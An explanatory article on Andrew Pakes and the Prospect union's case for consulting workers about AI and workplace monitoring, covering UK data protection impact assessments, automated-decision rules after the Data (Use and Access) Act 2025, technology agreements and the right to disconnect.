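# Andrew Pakes on consulting workers about AI, technology agreements and the right to disconnect

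## Andrew Pakes, Prospect and the case for consulting workers about AI

Andrew Pakes is a British politician who has been the Labour and Co-operative Member of Parliament for Peterborough since July 2024. Before that he led research and communications at Prospect, a trade union for engineers, scientists, civil servants and technology staff, where much of his work concerned how digital technology affects working life. He argued that employers should consult and negotiate with their staff before introducing artificial intelligence (AI) and monitoring software. He also wanted workers to have stronger rights over the data employers collect about them, and a right to disconnect from work outside working hours.

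Pakes was president of the National Union of Students from 1998 to 2000 and stood for Parliament twice unsuccessfully before winning a seat. By July 2019 he was signing articles as Prospect's director of communications and research. Prospect (2023) listed him in that post in its annual report for 2022, and Prospect's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) did the same for 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gave him a higher rank in a 2023 speaker's biography, *Andrew Pakes*, which lists him as deputy general secretary and research director. It also lists him as a member of the OECD's AI expert panel and of the AI working group of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. At the general election of 4 July 2024 he took Peterborough from the Conservatives by 118 votes, 13,418 to 13,300, according to the UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of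 Peterborough on 4 July 2024*.

Prospect ended 2023 with about 157,000 members, and the TUC has since put the figure at 163,000. The union has branches for air traffic controllers, Met Office staff, nuclear workers at Sellafield, BT employees and civil servants in many government departments, and its Bectu section organises people in film, television and theatre. Many of these members build or run advanced technology, which affects the tone of Pakes's argument and the evidence available to him.

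### Consultation, bargaining and algorithmic management

The distinction between consultation and collective bargaining is central to British industrial relations. In consultation, the employer informs workers or their representatives and considers their views, but makes the final decision. In collective bargaining, a union and an employer try to negotiate an agreement on pay, conditions or the use of technology, and the union can ballot for a strike if they fail. A union normally bargains only where it is recognised, which means that the employer accepts it, or legally has to accept it, as the bargaining partner for a group of workers.

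Algorithmic management is the use of software to allocate, monitor or assess work, or to make or inform decisions about workers. The labour lawyers Collins and Atkinson (2023), in *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain*, give the example of Amazon's warehouses, where staff carry handheld devices that show each task, its location and the expected speed. Amazon uses data from the devices to rank staff. The practice started in app-based driving and delivery and remains most concentrated there. Prospect lists no branches at delivery or ride-hailing apps, but its members were encountering milder versions. Prospect's *Digital technology* (2021) records that the Ministry of Defence had installed an attendance system that, according to its supplier's advertising, could start disciplinary procedures automatically.

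### Pakes's argument

Pakes set out his case most fully in the blog post *New technology can bring huge benefits* (July 2019). He criticised the government's industrial strategy, which he thought offered almost nothing on involving workers in technological change. He began with the number of jobs at risk. OECD estimates at the time gave more than one in ten UK jobs a probability of complete automation above 70%, and suggested that the tasks in another three in ten would change significantly. He also wrote that a growing number of employers were using AI in recruitment, promotion, work allocation, pay and performance management, and that there were widespread concerns about biased algorithms and about monitoring that went as far as timing toilet breaks.

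In February 2020 he took this further in *Why Big Data is becoming the front line in the battle*, whose examples include location tracking, keystroke logging and software that scores the mood of call-centre staff. UNI Global Union, an international federation to which Prospect belongs, had reported that a bank used such scores in appraisals. The software worked badly on women's voices and gave lower scores to people with ethnic-minority accents. All of this can happen without anyone losing a job, so a debate confined to job losses would leave it out.

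Pakes called himself a "tech optimist" in an interview with Davenport, *Andrew Pakes of Prospect union on the government's 'narrow and restricted' AI*, and did not think unions should resist the technology. He liked to repeat a Swedish union saying that workers should fear the old machines, not the new ones. He cared about how an employer introduces a system. He thought that doing it badly breeds resentment and adds to insecurity, while involving the workforce can raise productivity and improve the work, partly because the people who do a job know things about it that managers and software suppliers don't.

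Pakes relied on surveys for his next claim, that employers often decide alone. YouGov polling for Prospect in May 2019 found that 58% of working people had little or no confidence that their employer would consult or involve them in technological changes. In a survey of more than 7,000 Prospect members, 48% weren't sure what information their employer gathered on them, and 34% lacked confidence that the employer put it to appropriate uses. Both surveys measured trust rather than how many employers had consulted anyone, and the second covered only union members in mostly technical and professional jobs. Prospect's casework during the pandemic provides more direct evidence, though it consists of individual complaints. In a number of cases, employers had put tracking software on work devices without consulting the union or the staff.

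Pakes saw the same omission in national policy. In 2019 neither the government's AI Council nor its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had a worker representative in its governance. In 2023 the government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Pakes complained in Progressive Britain's *Missed opportunity in AI Summit* that the agenda covered existential risk and global standards but left out work and jobs. More than 100 labour and civic organisations, including Prospect, had signed an open letter making the same complaint.

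Pakes therefore concluded that workers need a collective say from the planning stage onwards. In the 2019 post, he grouped the remedies under trust, transparency and "transmission", meaning that workers should have some agency over how change reaches them. Organisations would have a duty to engage with their workforce, worker representatives would sit on the bodies that write guidance on algorithms, and companies that set up ethics committees would include employees on them. He also mentioned technology agreements, negotiated rules for introducing new systems, and a Prospect proposal that every business with more than 250 employees should have to commit to collective bargaining.

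The items on that list range from fairly mild to very demanding. A duty to engage would leave the final decision with managers. Pakes noted that only 15% of private-sector workers belonged to a union, so a commitment to bargain would change how most large firms operate. His terms don't always make clear which he means. In the February 2020 article, the "right to be consulted" concerns union seats on national bodies, while he calls the right to check and challenge an employer's use of data a "right to be involved". By September 2020, in *Collective voices on data*, he was asking for data to become part of collective bargaining and for changes to working arrangements after the pandemic to be negotiated.

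Prospect's guide, in its discussion of consent, gives one reason to consult workers collectively instead of asking each employee. An employee depends on the employer for a living and may fear the consequences of refusing, so individual agreement is a poor safeguard. Collins and Atkinson add a practical reason: understanding these systems takes technical expertise and access to information that may be confidential. A union can hire or train someone for that, which a single employee mostly can't do.

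### The four pillars

The guide, which Prospect published for its workplace representatives in December 2021 with Pakes as the contact for questions, turned the argument into four "pillars" of worker voice over technology:

- Transparency: workers have a right to know when an employer is planning or using data-collecting or automated technology, what data it gathers and why.
- Involvement: employers should consult workers and include them in impact assessments and reviews of new technology.
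- Collective bargaining: the use of workers' data and the introduction of new technology should be a subject for negotiation, as pay and conditions are.
- Redress: workers need a way to challenge discriminatory or harmful decisions, through the employer's own policies or through the law.

A diagram in the guide adds organising, meaning recruiting and mobilising members, alongside the four pillars. The pillars depend on one another to some extent, because representatives can't usefully comment on a system they haven't heard of, and a right to be heard is less useful if nobody can overturn a bad result.

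Prospect also argued directly to employers that badly handled technology can do lasting damage to the trust, engagement and morale on which productivity depends, and that the most successful organisations will be those that agree solutions with employees and their representatives. It cited two business sources. The consultants Deloitte had warned of a backlash over the abuse of people's data, and the CBI, a large employers' organisation, had urged companies to tackle mistrust through human oversight of AI and to "empower staff to engage with AI technology". Both support the claim that trust matters commercially. But as Prospect quotes them, neither organisation asks employers to consult a union, so the link between trust and collective consultation is Prospect's own.

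### What the law already gave workers

Under English law, the employer chooses the technology by default. Collins and Atkinson trace this to employers' property rights and their general liberty to do whatever the law does not forbid. They also cite a 1984 case, *Cresswell v Board of Inland Revenue*, to show that employees' implied contractual duties of obedience and cooperation extend to new technology. A British employer needs neither its employees' consent nor a collective agreement to introduce surveillance or algorithmic management, a position Collins and Atkinson contrast with that in France and Italy.

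Several statutes qualify that freedom. The broadest is the Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004, which apply to organisations with at least 50 employees. The employer has to negotiate an arrangement for informing and consulting the workforce if 2% of the employees, and at least 15 people, ask for one. Prospect's guide leaves out the 15-person minimum, which is the higher threshold in any organisation with fewer than 750 employees. It amounts to 15% of the staff in a firm of 100 and 30% in a firm of 50.

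If the two sides can't agree on their own arrangement, standard terms require the employer to consult "with a view to reaching agreement" on decisions likely to bring substantial changes in work organisation, which would include the introduction of many AI systems. In April 2020 the government cut the share of employees needed to trigger the regulations from 10% to 2%. In 2023, Collins and Atkinson thought it unclear whether the change would lead more workers to use the regulations, which had never become established in a country where workers usually express their views through unions.

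Recognised unions have a separate right to information. Under section 181 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, an employer must disclose information on request if the lack of it would materially impede the union in collective bargaining and if disclosing it would be good industrial relations practice. Guidance from Acas, the public body that promotes good workplace relations, suggests that this may include information about appraisal systems and planned changes in work methods or equipment. If the employer refuses, the union can complain to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal for such disputes.

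Health and safety law adds a duty to consult on the safety consequences of new technology. Collins and Atkinson think it is strongly arguable that this duty always covers algorithmic management, given the evidence that constant monitoring causes stress. Data protection law has its own procedure, the Data Protection Impact Assessment. Equality and unfair dismissal law can help workers after a system has harmed them, but doesn't give workers a say in whether the employer buys it.

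All this leaves most decisions with the employer. Consultation obliges managers to listen, but they may then go ahead anyway. Bargaining is stronger, but only 26% of UK employees are on terms set by collective agreement, according to OECD figures cited by Collins and Atkinson. A union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure, rather than by the employer's agreement, gains a right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. It could therefore raise an algorithm that sets shift patterns, but couldn't insist on discussing one that sifts job applicants, hands out tasks or scores performance. Even on those subjects where it can bargain, the law doesn't compel the employer to agree, and there is no compulsory arbitration if talks fail. Most employers also buy these systems ready-made, and the union has no right to negotiate with the company that designed them. This was the position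 in 2023, before the Employment Rights Act 2025.

### Does consultation improve results?

Pakes wrote in 2019 that economies where workers have representation spend the most on research and development over the long term, and that employers who recognise unions are more likely to train their staff. He gave no figures for either claim, and both are associations that could have other explanations. Countries with strong unions differ from Britain in many other ways, and firms that train their staff may be more likely to get on with a union anyway.

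More recent British evidence comes from the Pissarides Review, a research programme on technology and work whose findings appear in the Institute for the Future of Work's *Final Report of the Pissarides Review into the Future of Work* (2025). James Hayton, who co-wrote the report, said through Warwick Business School that companies whose personnel practices develop and value employees' skills "tend to see more positive impacts" from technology. He attributed the effects on jobs and job quality both to the system itself and to how managers choose to implement it. This is good support for the second step of Pakes's argument but weaker support for the last. The tendency Hayton described doesn't show that the personnel practices caused the better results, and a company can value its employees' skills without consulting them about software, let alone bargaining with a union.

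The TUC makes a stronger claim, quoting Microsoft's *Future of Work 2025* report that centring workers' voice in the design of AI "boosts productivity, satisfaction, and skill growth". Showing that causal effect would require a study comparing similar workplaces that did and didn't involve their staff, ideally before and after the same technology arrived. It would also have to rule out the possibility that better-run firms both involve their staff more and get better results for other reasons. Microsoft's claim also concerns the design of AI tools, which is different from a British employer consulting a union about a product it has already chosen.

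The mechanism is still plausible, and Prospect's guide illustrates it with a case from the Animal and Plant Health Agency. The agency introduced software that chose and ordered the farm visits of its field staff, who had previously used their own judgement. Prospect's branch at the agency objected that managers might use the software to monitor performance. The agency eventually dropped it because it was less efficient than letting staff plan their own visits. Had the agency asked staff first, it might have found this out more cheaply. But the branch's recorded objection was about monitoring, and the inefficiency emerged through use in the field. The case therefore shows that workers may have relevant knowledge, but not that consultation would have drawn it out.

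Some arguments for giving workers a say hold even if it does nothing for productivity. The IPPR, a left-leaning think tank, argues that if workers have no part in decisions about AI, a few firms and shareholders may capture the gains. Collins and Atkinson hold that taking part in decisions about one's own work has value in itself, because it treats people as equals. Employers worried about costs have less reason to be persuaded by these arguments, which is presumably why Prospect led with trust when it addressed employers.

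Employers can object that consultation takes time. Suppliers change their products often, competitors may not wait, and managers responsible for the results will want to choose the tools. Conservative ministers took a similar view of regulation more broadly. They preferred a sector-led approach to AI without new general legislation, and presented their data protection reforms as a way of "reducing the burdens on business".

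Pakes replied that Prospect's members "don't want us to be a barrier to new technology". They wanted the union to make sure that employers involved them in introducing it, and many worked in industries that depend on it. He also cited a technology lawyer whose clients had begun to see AI ethics as no more optional than health and safety. Employers already accept some delay for safety, and Pakes maintained that the businesses with the best safety records are those that respect an independent voice for workers.

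The objection about managers' freedom is weak against consultation, since the employer still decides. It is stronger against "co-determination" of how employers develop and use technology, which Prospect's guide also demands and which would require managers to share the decision. Delay is a real drawback in either case, and its size depends on when talks start. Managers can still change the specification before they sign a contract, but afterwards they may have to pay the supplier for every change.

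## Technology agreements and data rights at work

Pakes thought data would decide more and more of what unions argue about, such as who gets hired, promoted, disciplined or paid more. The headline of his February 2020 article called data the front line in the battle for workers' rights, and that September he wrote that "Data is the frontline of our civil and economic rights". LabourList's *Surveillance isn't new* (2022) used the phrase "the new frontline of industrial relations" and gave the economic reason that connectivity and data were replacing physical assets as the basis of economic power. Pakes's own reason was that an employer with enough data can draw inferences about people that they never see and can't correct. He contrasted the alarm over facial recognition in public places with the near silence about monitoring at work, and he found the usual talk of individual privacy too narrow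 because it leaves out people's livelihoods.

In 2020 this was still partly a forecast. Prospect cited a 2018 finding by the CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, that 14% of UK organisations used machine learning and AI to produce reports on their staff. In November 2020, a YouGov survey found that 20% of employers had adopted monitoring software for staff working remotely or intended to do so.

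Prospect's evidence about trust came from a survey of over 7,500 of its members, according to its *Right to Disconnect* (2021). Of those surveyed, 48% lacked confidence that they knew what data their employer collected, and 34% lacked confidence in how the employer used it. So at least 14% were unsure what was collected but didn't express distrust of how it was used. A clear notice might be enough for them, but the 34% would need some way to limit what the employer does.

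### Why consent is a weak safeguard

Under the UK GDPR, an employer needs a lawful basis for using personal data, and consent is one of six. Workers have to give it freely and be able to withdraw it without suffering for it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, shares Prospect's view that employees can rarely refuse freely, and advises in *Data protection and monitoring workers* that consent is not usually appropriate in employment. Its example of where consent can work is an employer that wants staff to sign in to devices with biometric data, offers a PIN code to anyone who declines, and treats both groups alike.

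Writing monitoring into the employment contract rarely gives the employer a lawful basis for it. The ICO considers a clause announcing productivity cameras insufficient, because there are less intrusive ways to improve productivity. The most flexible basis is "legitimate interests", which applies if the employer has a legitimate purpose, the monitoring is necessary for it, and workers' interests do not outweigh it. In one ICO example, an employer discovers that a few remote staff started later than they had recorded, and gives senior managers access to automatic webcam images. This probably breaks the law, because the employer could have checked log-on times instead.

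An employer can't rely on consent that workers didn't feel free to refuse, but it can often monitor them on another legal basis, such as its legitimate interests. Workers may object to monitoring on that basis, but the employer can override the objection if it has compelling grounds. Workers' protection therefore depends largely on how well the employer has justified the system and whether anyone outside management can question that justification.

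### A Data Protection Impact Assessment, step by step

That questioning can happen in the DPIA. Prospect's *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, a November 2020 guide for union representatives with Pakes as the contact, came out of the union's work with the Institute for the Future of Work. An employer must complete a DPIA before it uses personal data in any way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The ICO's examples include processing workers' biometric data, keystroke monitoring, and monitoring that could cost workers money, such as performance management. Prospect thinks that almost any technology for monitoring or evaluating staff will require a DPIA, because the monitoring is systematic and employees are poorly placed to refuse it. The employer must also do its own assessment rather than rely on the manufacturer's.

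The ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?* sets out seven steps, after which organisations put the results into the project plan and keep them under review. Prospect lists nine steps and wants unions involved from the first decision to the last review. Prospect presents its questions as a checklist, and each appears here beside the step it fits best.

| Step | What the employer does | What a representative can ask |
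|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the need | Decides whether the system requires a DPIA | If you aren't doing one, why not? Which DPIAs on staff data already exist? |
| 2. Describe the processing | Sets out the data, its sources, its uses and who sees it | Why do you need this data? Does another company process it, or does it go overseas? |
| 3. Consider consultation | Decides whose views to seek | If you won't consult union representatives, what are your reasons? |
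| 4. Assess necessity and proportionality | Checks whether the plan serves its purpose and whether another way would do | What is the lawful basis? Is this the minimum amount of data? |
| 5. Assess risks | Judges how likely and how severe any harm would be | How did you identify risks to individuals and to the workforce as a group? |
| 6. Reduce risks | Considers collecting less, keeping it for less time or using different technology | Can staff opt out? Can you make the data anonymous? |
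| 7. Sign off | Records which risks it has removed, reduced or accepted | How will you record the outcome, and will the union take part? |
| 8. Put the results into the plan | Assigns actions to named people | Which of the agreed changes are in the project plan? |
| 9. Review | Checks whether the risks have changed | When is the next review? How will you check a system that learns or adapts? |

Representatives have the most influence in the early steps. Prospect lists consultation during procurement among the ways of reducing risk, and at that stage a representative can still ask for a product that collects less data. By sign-off, the employer may have little room to change the product. The employer can also accept a risk after hearing objections, and has to consult the ICO first only if the risk is high and it can't reduce it. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, although the ICO calls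 publication good practice, so a representative who doesn't ask for the assessment may never see it.

### Does the law oblige employers to consult?

In its 2021 guide, Prospect told representatives that employers are "legally obliged to consult workers over the use of surveillance technology". In another passage, it said this duty applies whenever an employer extracts workers' data.

That claim is too strong. Article 35(9) of the UK GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), begins: "Where appropriate, the controller shall seek the views of data subjects or their representatives". Here, the "controller" is the employer and the "data subjects" are its workers. The rest of the sentence protects commercial and public interests and the security of the processing. Prospect's 2020 guide left out "where appropriate" when quoting the provision,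 though a box on the same page included those words in its summary of the regulator's advice.

The duty to consult is part of the DPIA, so it doesn't arise every time an employer handles staff data. An ordinary payroll, for example, uses plenty of personal data but doesn't necessarily create the high risk that makes a DPIA mandatory. An employer can also bypass the union and survey its staff directly, because the duty is to consult workers or their representatives.

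The ICO's guidance is firmer than the bare text but does not go as far as Prospect's claim. Employers "should" seek and document the views of workers or their representatives unless they have a good reason not to, which they should record. Acceptable reasons include that consultation would compromise commercial confidentiality, undermine security, or be disproportionate or impracticable. An employer that goes against workers' views needs to document why.

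The ICO chose the word "should" deliberately. When it consulted on its draft monitoring guidance in 2022–23, some of the 38 respondents asked whether the law required employers to consult workers. One complained that the burden of consulting might prevent monitoring altogether. The ICO replied, according to its *Consultation on draft employment practices and data protection*, that by "consulting" it had meant discussing the plans with workers and making them aware of what was coming. It reworded the guidance and separated legal requirements from good practice.

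Prospect's position is stronger in the typical case than as a general rule. An employer planning keystroke monitoring knows who its staff are and how to reach them, so it would struggle to show that asking them was impracticable. Health and safety law may add a firmer duty. But a manager who has read Article 35 can rebut a representative who claims that the UK GDPR always requires consultation with the union. Pakes himself asked the ICO in September 2020 to be much clearer about workers' role in DPIAs, which he would hardly have needed to do if the duty were plain.

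### Automated decisions after the 2025 Act

The law on automated decisions has changed since Prospect wrote its guide. In 2021 the union told representatives that employers had to inform workers about decisions made solely by automated means and review them on request. Those rights rested on a general rule that employers couldn't, with narrow exceptions, leave decisions with legal or similarly significant effects entirely to software.

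The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that prohibition from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Employers may now generally let software alone make such decisions if they give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

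Suppose a retailer's software rejects a job applicant on the basis of an application form. The retailer needed one of the exceptions to do this before February 2026, but now it needs the safeguards instead. The rule is stricter if the software used health data or another protected category, such as ethnicity or union membership. The retailer then needs either the applicant's explicit consent or a contractual or legal justification combined with a substantial public interest. Applicants who want the job are hardly freer than employees to refuse consent.

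Human review has therefore survived, though LabourList warned in 2022 that some people wanted to scrap it. However, the law firm Littler judges in *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* that the Act makes automated decisions significantly easier for employers in the UK than in the EU.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human takes a "meaningful" part in it, and ministers can define "meaningful" further by regulation. A manager who approves every ranking without examining how it was produced may not count. In *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO found that many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) noted that organisations applied meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO began consulting on new guidance in March 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*,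 expected a final version later in the year, with a statutory code to follow.

All four safeguards are individual rights that apply after software has made a decision. They give the workforce no say over which system the employer buys or what the system rewards.

### What a technology agreement adds

A technology agreement is meant to fill that gap, with negotiated rules that run from planning to review. Prospect recommends a four-step process that the Institute for the Future of Work helped develop with Community, another union:

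1. Identify the technology and its purpose.
2. Assess its impact on work.
3. Hold dialogue and meaningful consultation.
4. Agree an action plan.

The steps resemble those of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but a DPIA focuses on personal data and the risks of using it. A technology agreement can also cover pay, workload, skills and job quality. When Prospect asked nearly 70 activists and representatives about priorities in 2020, one suggestion was not to bargain for rights that data protection law already gives. The clauses Prospect recommends are most useful where they go beyond those legal rights.

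The employer commits to involving the union at every stage, from planning and procurement to monitoring the system in use, perhaps through a standing committee. Article 35 requires a review of a DPIA only where necessary, and at least when the risk changes, but an agreement can set fixed dates for reviews.

Limits on monitoring would cover proportionality, transparency and legitimate uses, and workers would have a way to challenge the results. The reuse clause deals with information collected for one purpose and then used for another. In the ICO's example, an employer records office network connections to see whether it has enough desks. It shouldn't then use the records to manage performance without a new lawful basis and without reassessing whether this is necessary. Prospect's casework included employers using data from productivity software in performance reviews without consulting anyone.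 An agreement can rule out such reuse, even where the law leaves an employer room to argue that the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

Prospect's human review clause commits the employer to having the staff and procedures needed to act promptly on requests. A union could ask for more, such as review of any decision in which a manager relied heavily on a score. That would avoid arguments over what "meaningful" means. The retraining clause covers workers who lose some or all of their role to the technology. Neither the DPIA rules nor the four safeguards include anything similar.

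### The farm-visit software as a worked example

The Animal and Plant Health Agency's scheduling software illustrates how the steps might work. Reportedly, the software planned farm visits, Prospect's branch worried about monitoring, and the agency dropped the system because staff planned their visits more efficiently themselves. The other details in this example are hypothetical.

At the first step, the agency would state its purpose, such as fewer hours on the road, list the data the software records, and say whether managers could see one person's movements. The second step would cover the branch's reported worry and a question the branch isn't known to have raised, which is what field staff take into account that the software can't. Staff might mention a farmer who is only in before noon, or a visit that always overruns. The agency could then run a trial in which some teams follow the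 software and others plan for themselves, and compare miles driven and visits completed.

At the third step, managers and the branch would go through the results before the agency committed to a full roll-out. They might agree that staff can override the routes the software suggests. The action plan would record their agreement that the agency would not use location records in appraisals, would delete them after a fixed period, and would withdraw the software if it hadn't improved on the staff's own planning within three months.

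The trial matters most here because talks about surveillance alone could have produced a good privacy rule for a scheduling system that still planned the visits badly. The trial takes time, and a small one might give misleading results if the teams covered different kinds of terrain. But the agency would have known beforehand what result would make it stop.

### Agreements in practice

In most of the arrangements Prospect reports, unions negotiated how a technology would be used rather than keeping it out. Northumbrian Water agreed to give drivers full access to their own data when it introduced vehicle tracking. At the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, Prospect linked significantly higher pay for professional staff to new technology and an expectation that staff would be contactable. Ireland's Financial Services Union won commitments from Ulster Bank not to sell employees' data. Natural Resources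 Wales consulted unions on tracking lone workers so that it could find them in an emergency, and the system was welcome as a safety measure.

Pakes wrote in February 2020 that unions at the Environment Agency had negotiated a "privacy switch" for vehicle tracking, which staff could use when not on business. But Prospect's guide, almost two years later, recorded only that unions had "sought to negotiate" one for the agency's leased cars, so it is unclear whether they secured it.

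The BT and Welsh arrangements differ in reach and detail. At BT Group, Prospect members set up a data rights sub-committee to concentrate expertise on the company's systems. The committee obtained assurances and rules on how BT used monitoring data and how it used machine learning to analyse and redesign workflows, though important issues remained unresolved in December 2021. Such a committee can follow one employer's systems closely as they change, but it does not directly help people who work elsewhere.

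The Welsh principles cover far more people in less detail. The Workforce Partnership Council, which brings together unions, the Welsh Government and public service employers, drew up five principles for digital change and listed what would count as evidence of following them. The evidence for employee voice is regular structured meetings with unions about new technology, and the evidence for health and wellbeing is risk and equality assessments that employers review with unions. These requirements make compliance easier to check than a general promise would, although an employer could hold all the meetings and still ignore what unions say.

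In a more recent US agreement, the public-service union SEIU Local 668 negotiated protections specifically on AI with the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania. The agreement is one of three cases in *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI. The non-profit concluded from the Pennsylvania case that unions should seek broad, high-level agreements and then extend them to other groups of workers, and that employers get better policies when they treat workers as experts. The agreement's breadth is closer to the Welsh model than to BT's, and its use of workers' expertise is what Pakes had asked for. The evidence comes from interviews with the union and the state, both of which had reason to view their own agreement favourably. It shows that such an agreement is possible, but not how the work changed afterwards.

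### Workplaces without a union

All these arrangements depended on an existing union. Prospect's *Union rights* puts union membership in the private sector at 12% of the workforce, below the 15% that Pakes cited in 2019. A warehouse or call centre with no recognised union has nobody to sign a technology agreement, and its staff may face heavier monitoring than Prospect's engineers and scientists. Even established unions can lack technical expertise. Labour leaders in all three of Partnership on AI's cases relied on technical support from allied unions, federations or academics.

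Data protection law applies in these workplaces and gives unions a limited role. A worker can authorise an outside body to complain on their behalf, so a union could take up a member's case even where the employer doesn't recognise it. It is doubtful that such rights can replace bargaining. *Data Rights for Workers*, an American legal article, argues that data protection laws would give workers little protection even if legislators extended them to employment, because they are designed around the privacy of individual consumers. This criticism applies less to Britain, because the UK GDPR already covers workers and allows for their representatives. But it still applies to access requests, objections and challenges to automated decisions, which an individual has to start, often against an employer they depend on.

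For *What do data rights do for workers?*, Dencik et al. (2024) interviewed 15 British unions about this route. They chose the UK partly because its weak labour regulation and tough restrictions on unions suggested a larger role for new legal frameworks. Pakes's programme fits that expectation because he wanted representatives to use DPIAs at once, while Prospect campaigned for stronger law.

In 2021 Prospect proposed a stronger law, including digital rights from the first day of a job, a legal obligation to consult workers and unions, and a duty on employers to explain automated decisions and provide human oversight. IPPR's *Negotiating the future of work* also argues that legislation is needed because UK law gives workers little influence over surveillance technology.

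A statutory duty to consult would close the gap left by "where appropriate". In workplaces without a union, employers would have to consult elected representatives, who would need paid time to do the job, access to technical advice and protection from reprisals. The penalty for failing to consult would have to be large enough that employers didn't treat it as a cost of buying software. Legislation could hardly settle in advance whether a field vet may override a route or who sees a driver's location on a Sunday, but it could make an employer discuss those questions before signing the contract.

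## The right to disconnect

Pakes also wanted employers to talk to their staff about when they could be contacted at home. Under a right to disconnect, workers can ignore work messages outside their normal hours without being penalised. Prospect launched a guide to the idea in November 2020 and pressed the Conservative government to legislate. Labour later adopted the policy and then dropped it.

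In a fuller guide of May 2021, with Pakes again as the contact, Prospect took three principles from a code of practice that Ireland had introduced a month earlier:

1. Employees have a right not to work routinely outside normal hours.
2. Employers may not penalise them for refusing to attend to work matters outside those hours.
3. Everyone has a duty to respect other people's right to disconnect, for example by not routinely emailing or calling them outside their hours.

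The third principle applies to colleagues as well as managers. The word "routinely" allows for the occasional urgent call. Normal hours can differ between people, so a parent might work in the evening and be unavailable in the late afternoon.

### Why Pakes linked it to monitoring and AI

In a November 2020 LabourList article, Prospect discussed late emails, video calls and surveillance software together, and complained that workers "don't always get a say" over how employers use technology, even in workers' own homes. Pakes (2021), in *The right to disconnect*, added automated decisions that organisations had adopted "without thinking through the consequences". He wanted employers to negotiate these changes with staff, and the law to limit how employers monitor staff and use their data. A year later, in *A 'Right to Disconnect' would help protect workers' mental health*, he asked the government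 to require employers to work with their staff on disconnect policies, and to introduce new protections against invasive monitoring.

In each case Pakes objected that the employer had changed people's working lives without their agreement. A poll from April 2021 gave him some direct evidence. Prospect (2021) reported that only 22% of workers said their employer had consulted them about future working patterns, and 37% did not expect to be consulted. One in four home workers said their employer had introduced monitoring. These answers concern what employers had done, so they support Pakes better than the earlier surveys of trust do, although many firms had not yet settled their plans.

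The right to disconnect has a looser connection with AI, since a manager can interrupt someone's day off with an ordinary email. The connection is closest in the rule against penalizing workers who disconnect. Suppose an employer promises that nobody has to answer messages at night, but its performance software scores staff on how quickly they reply. Someone who relies on the promise gets a lower score, even though no manager decided to punish them. A disconnect policy would therefore need a rule on monitoring data, like those in a technology agreement.

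### Three routes, and the one Prospect chose

The first route in Prospect's guide is an agreement between an employer and a union, which needs no new law. The telecoms company Telefónica signed one in 2018. Ireland's Financial Services Union drafted a template in which a bank promises not to contact staff outside agreed hours, unless they are on call or have expressly agreed to it. The bank also commits to paying eligible staff overtime and standby allowances.

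The second is a law that makes employers negotiate. France has required this of companies with 50 or more employees since 2017. Regier (2026) explains in *Who Benefits From Right-to-Disconnect Legislation in Europe?* that these companies don't have to reach an agreement. If talks fail, the employer should draw up a charter by itself.

The third is a law or code that sets out more of the content. Prospect gave Ireland as its example, but the Irish code is not binding and leaves employers to work out a policy with their staff. Portugal is a better example, because employers there have had a duty since January 2022 not to contact employees outside working hours.

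Prospect wanted something close to the French model but weaker. It asked for a law requiring all employers to consult employees and their representatives "with the aim of agreeing a set of rules". It rejected uniform government rules, partly because of CIPD survey findings that about a third of workers said remote access stopped them from switching off, but 51% said it helped them to work flexibly.

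Prospect's press releases went further than the guide and described a policy that would require companies to "negotiate with their staff and agree rules". Taken literally, that would force companies to reach an agreement with their staff, which even France doesn't do.

The Independent went further still with the headline *Calls for ban on out-of-hours emails from bosses*, which attributed to Prospect a demand it hadn't made. The BBC also wrote of a ban. Employment Law Worldview, a legal blog that was otherwise scathing about the idea, pointed out that Prospect "doesn't actually want the Government to ban anything". The misunderstanding probably hurt the campaign. In the Independent article, a CIPD adviser warned that the policy could be "over-prescriptive", a criticism that fits a ban much better than a duty to hold talks.

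### Emergencies: the Victoria Police clause

Some employers have to call people at night. The Police Association Victoria, a police union in Australia, won a clause in 2020 that deals with this, and Prospect recommended it to its branches as an example. The clause requires managers to respect leave and rest days and avoid contacting staff outside work hours "unless it's an emergency or genuine welfare matter".

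The association used examples to explain the exceptions. A manager may recall an officer for a bushfire or a terrorist attack, but may not ring to ask about a piece of correspondence. A manager also may not phone someone on a rest day about a change to Saturday's shift if that person is back at work the next day. Managers may check on an officer the day after a critical incident, but they may not call someone who is off sick, ask how they are and then ask where a file is.

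In most of these cases the test is whether the matter can wait until the next shift. That test would also suit Prospect's members in air traffic control or at nuclear sites, where a complete ban on calls could be dangerous. But the clause is short, and a manager under pressure may call many things an emergency, so a union copying it would do well to write the examples into the agreement.

### What the April 2021 poll measured

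The campaign's best-known figures come from an Opinium poll. Prospect's *Two-thirds of UK home workers back a 'Right to Disconnect', poll shows* (2021) reports that 66% of people working remotely supported a right to disconnect, 32% were finding it hard to switch off fully, and 30% were working more unpaid hours than before the pandemic, including 18% who were working at least four extra hours a week.

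Press reports differed on whom Opinium had surveyed. Hellard, in *Union urges ministers to give remote workers a 'right to disconnect'*, reported a sample of 2,248 workers and applied the 66% figure to all of them. UNLEASH's *Employees must have the right to disconnect from work, says UK union* (2021) applied the 32% figure to 4,005 people. Personnel Today's *Give remote workers right to disconnect, urges union* gave the sample as 2,428.

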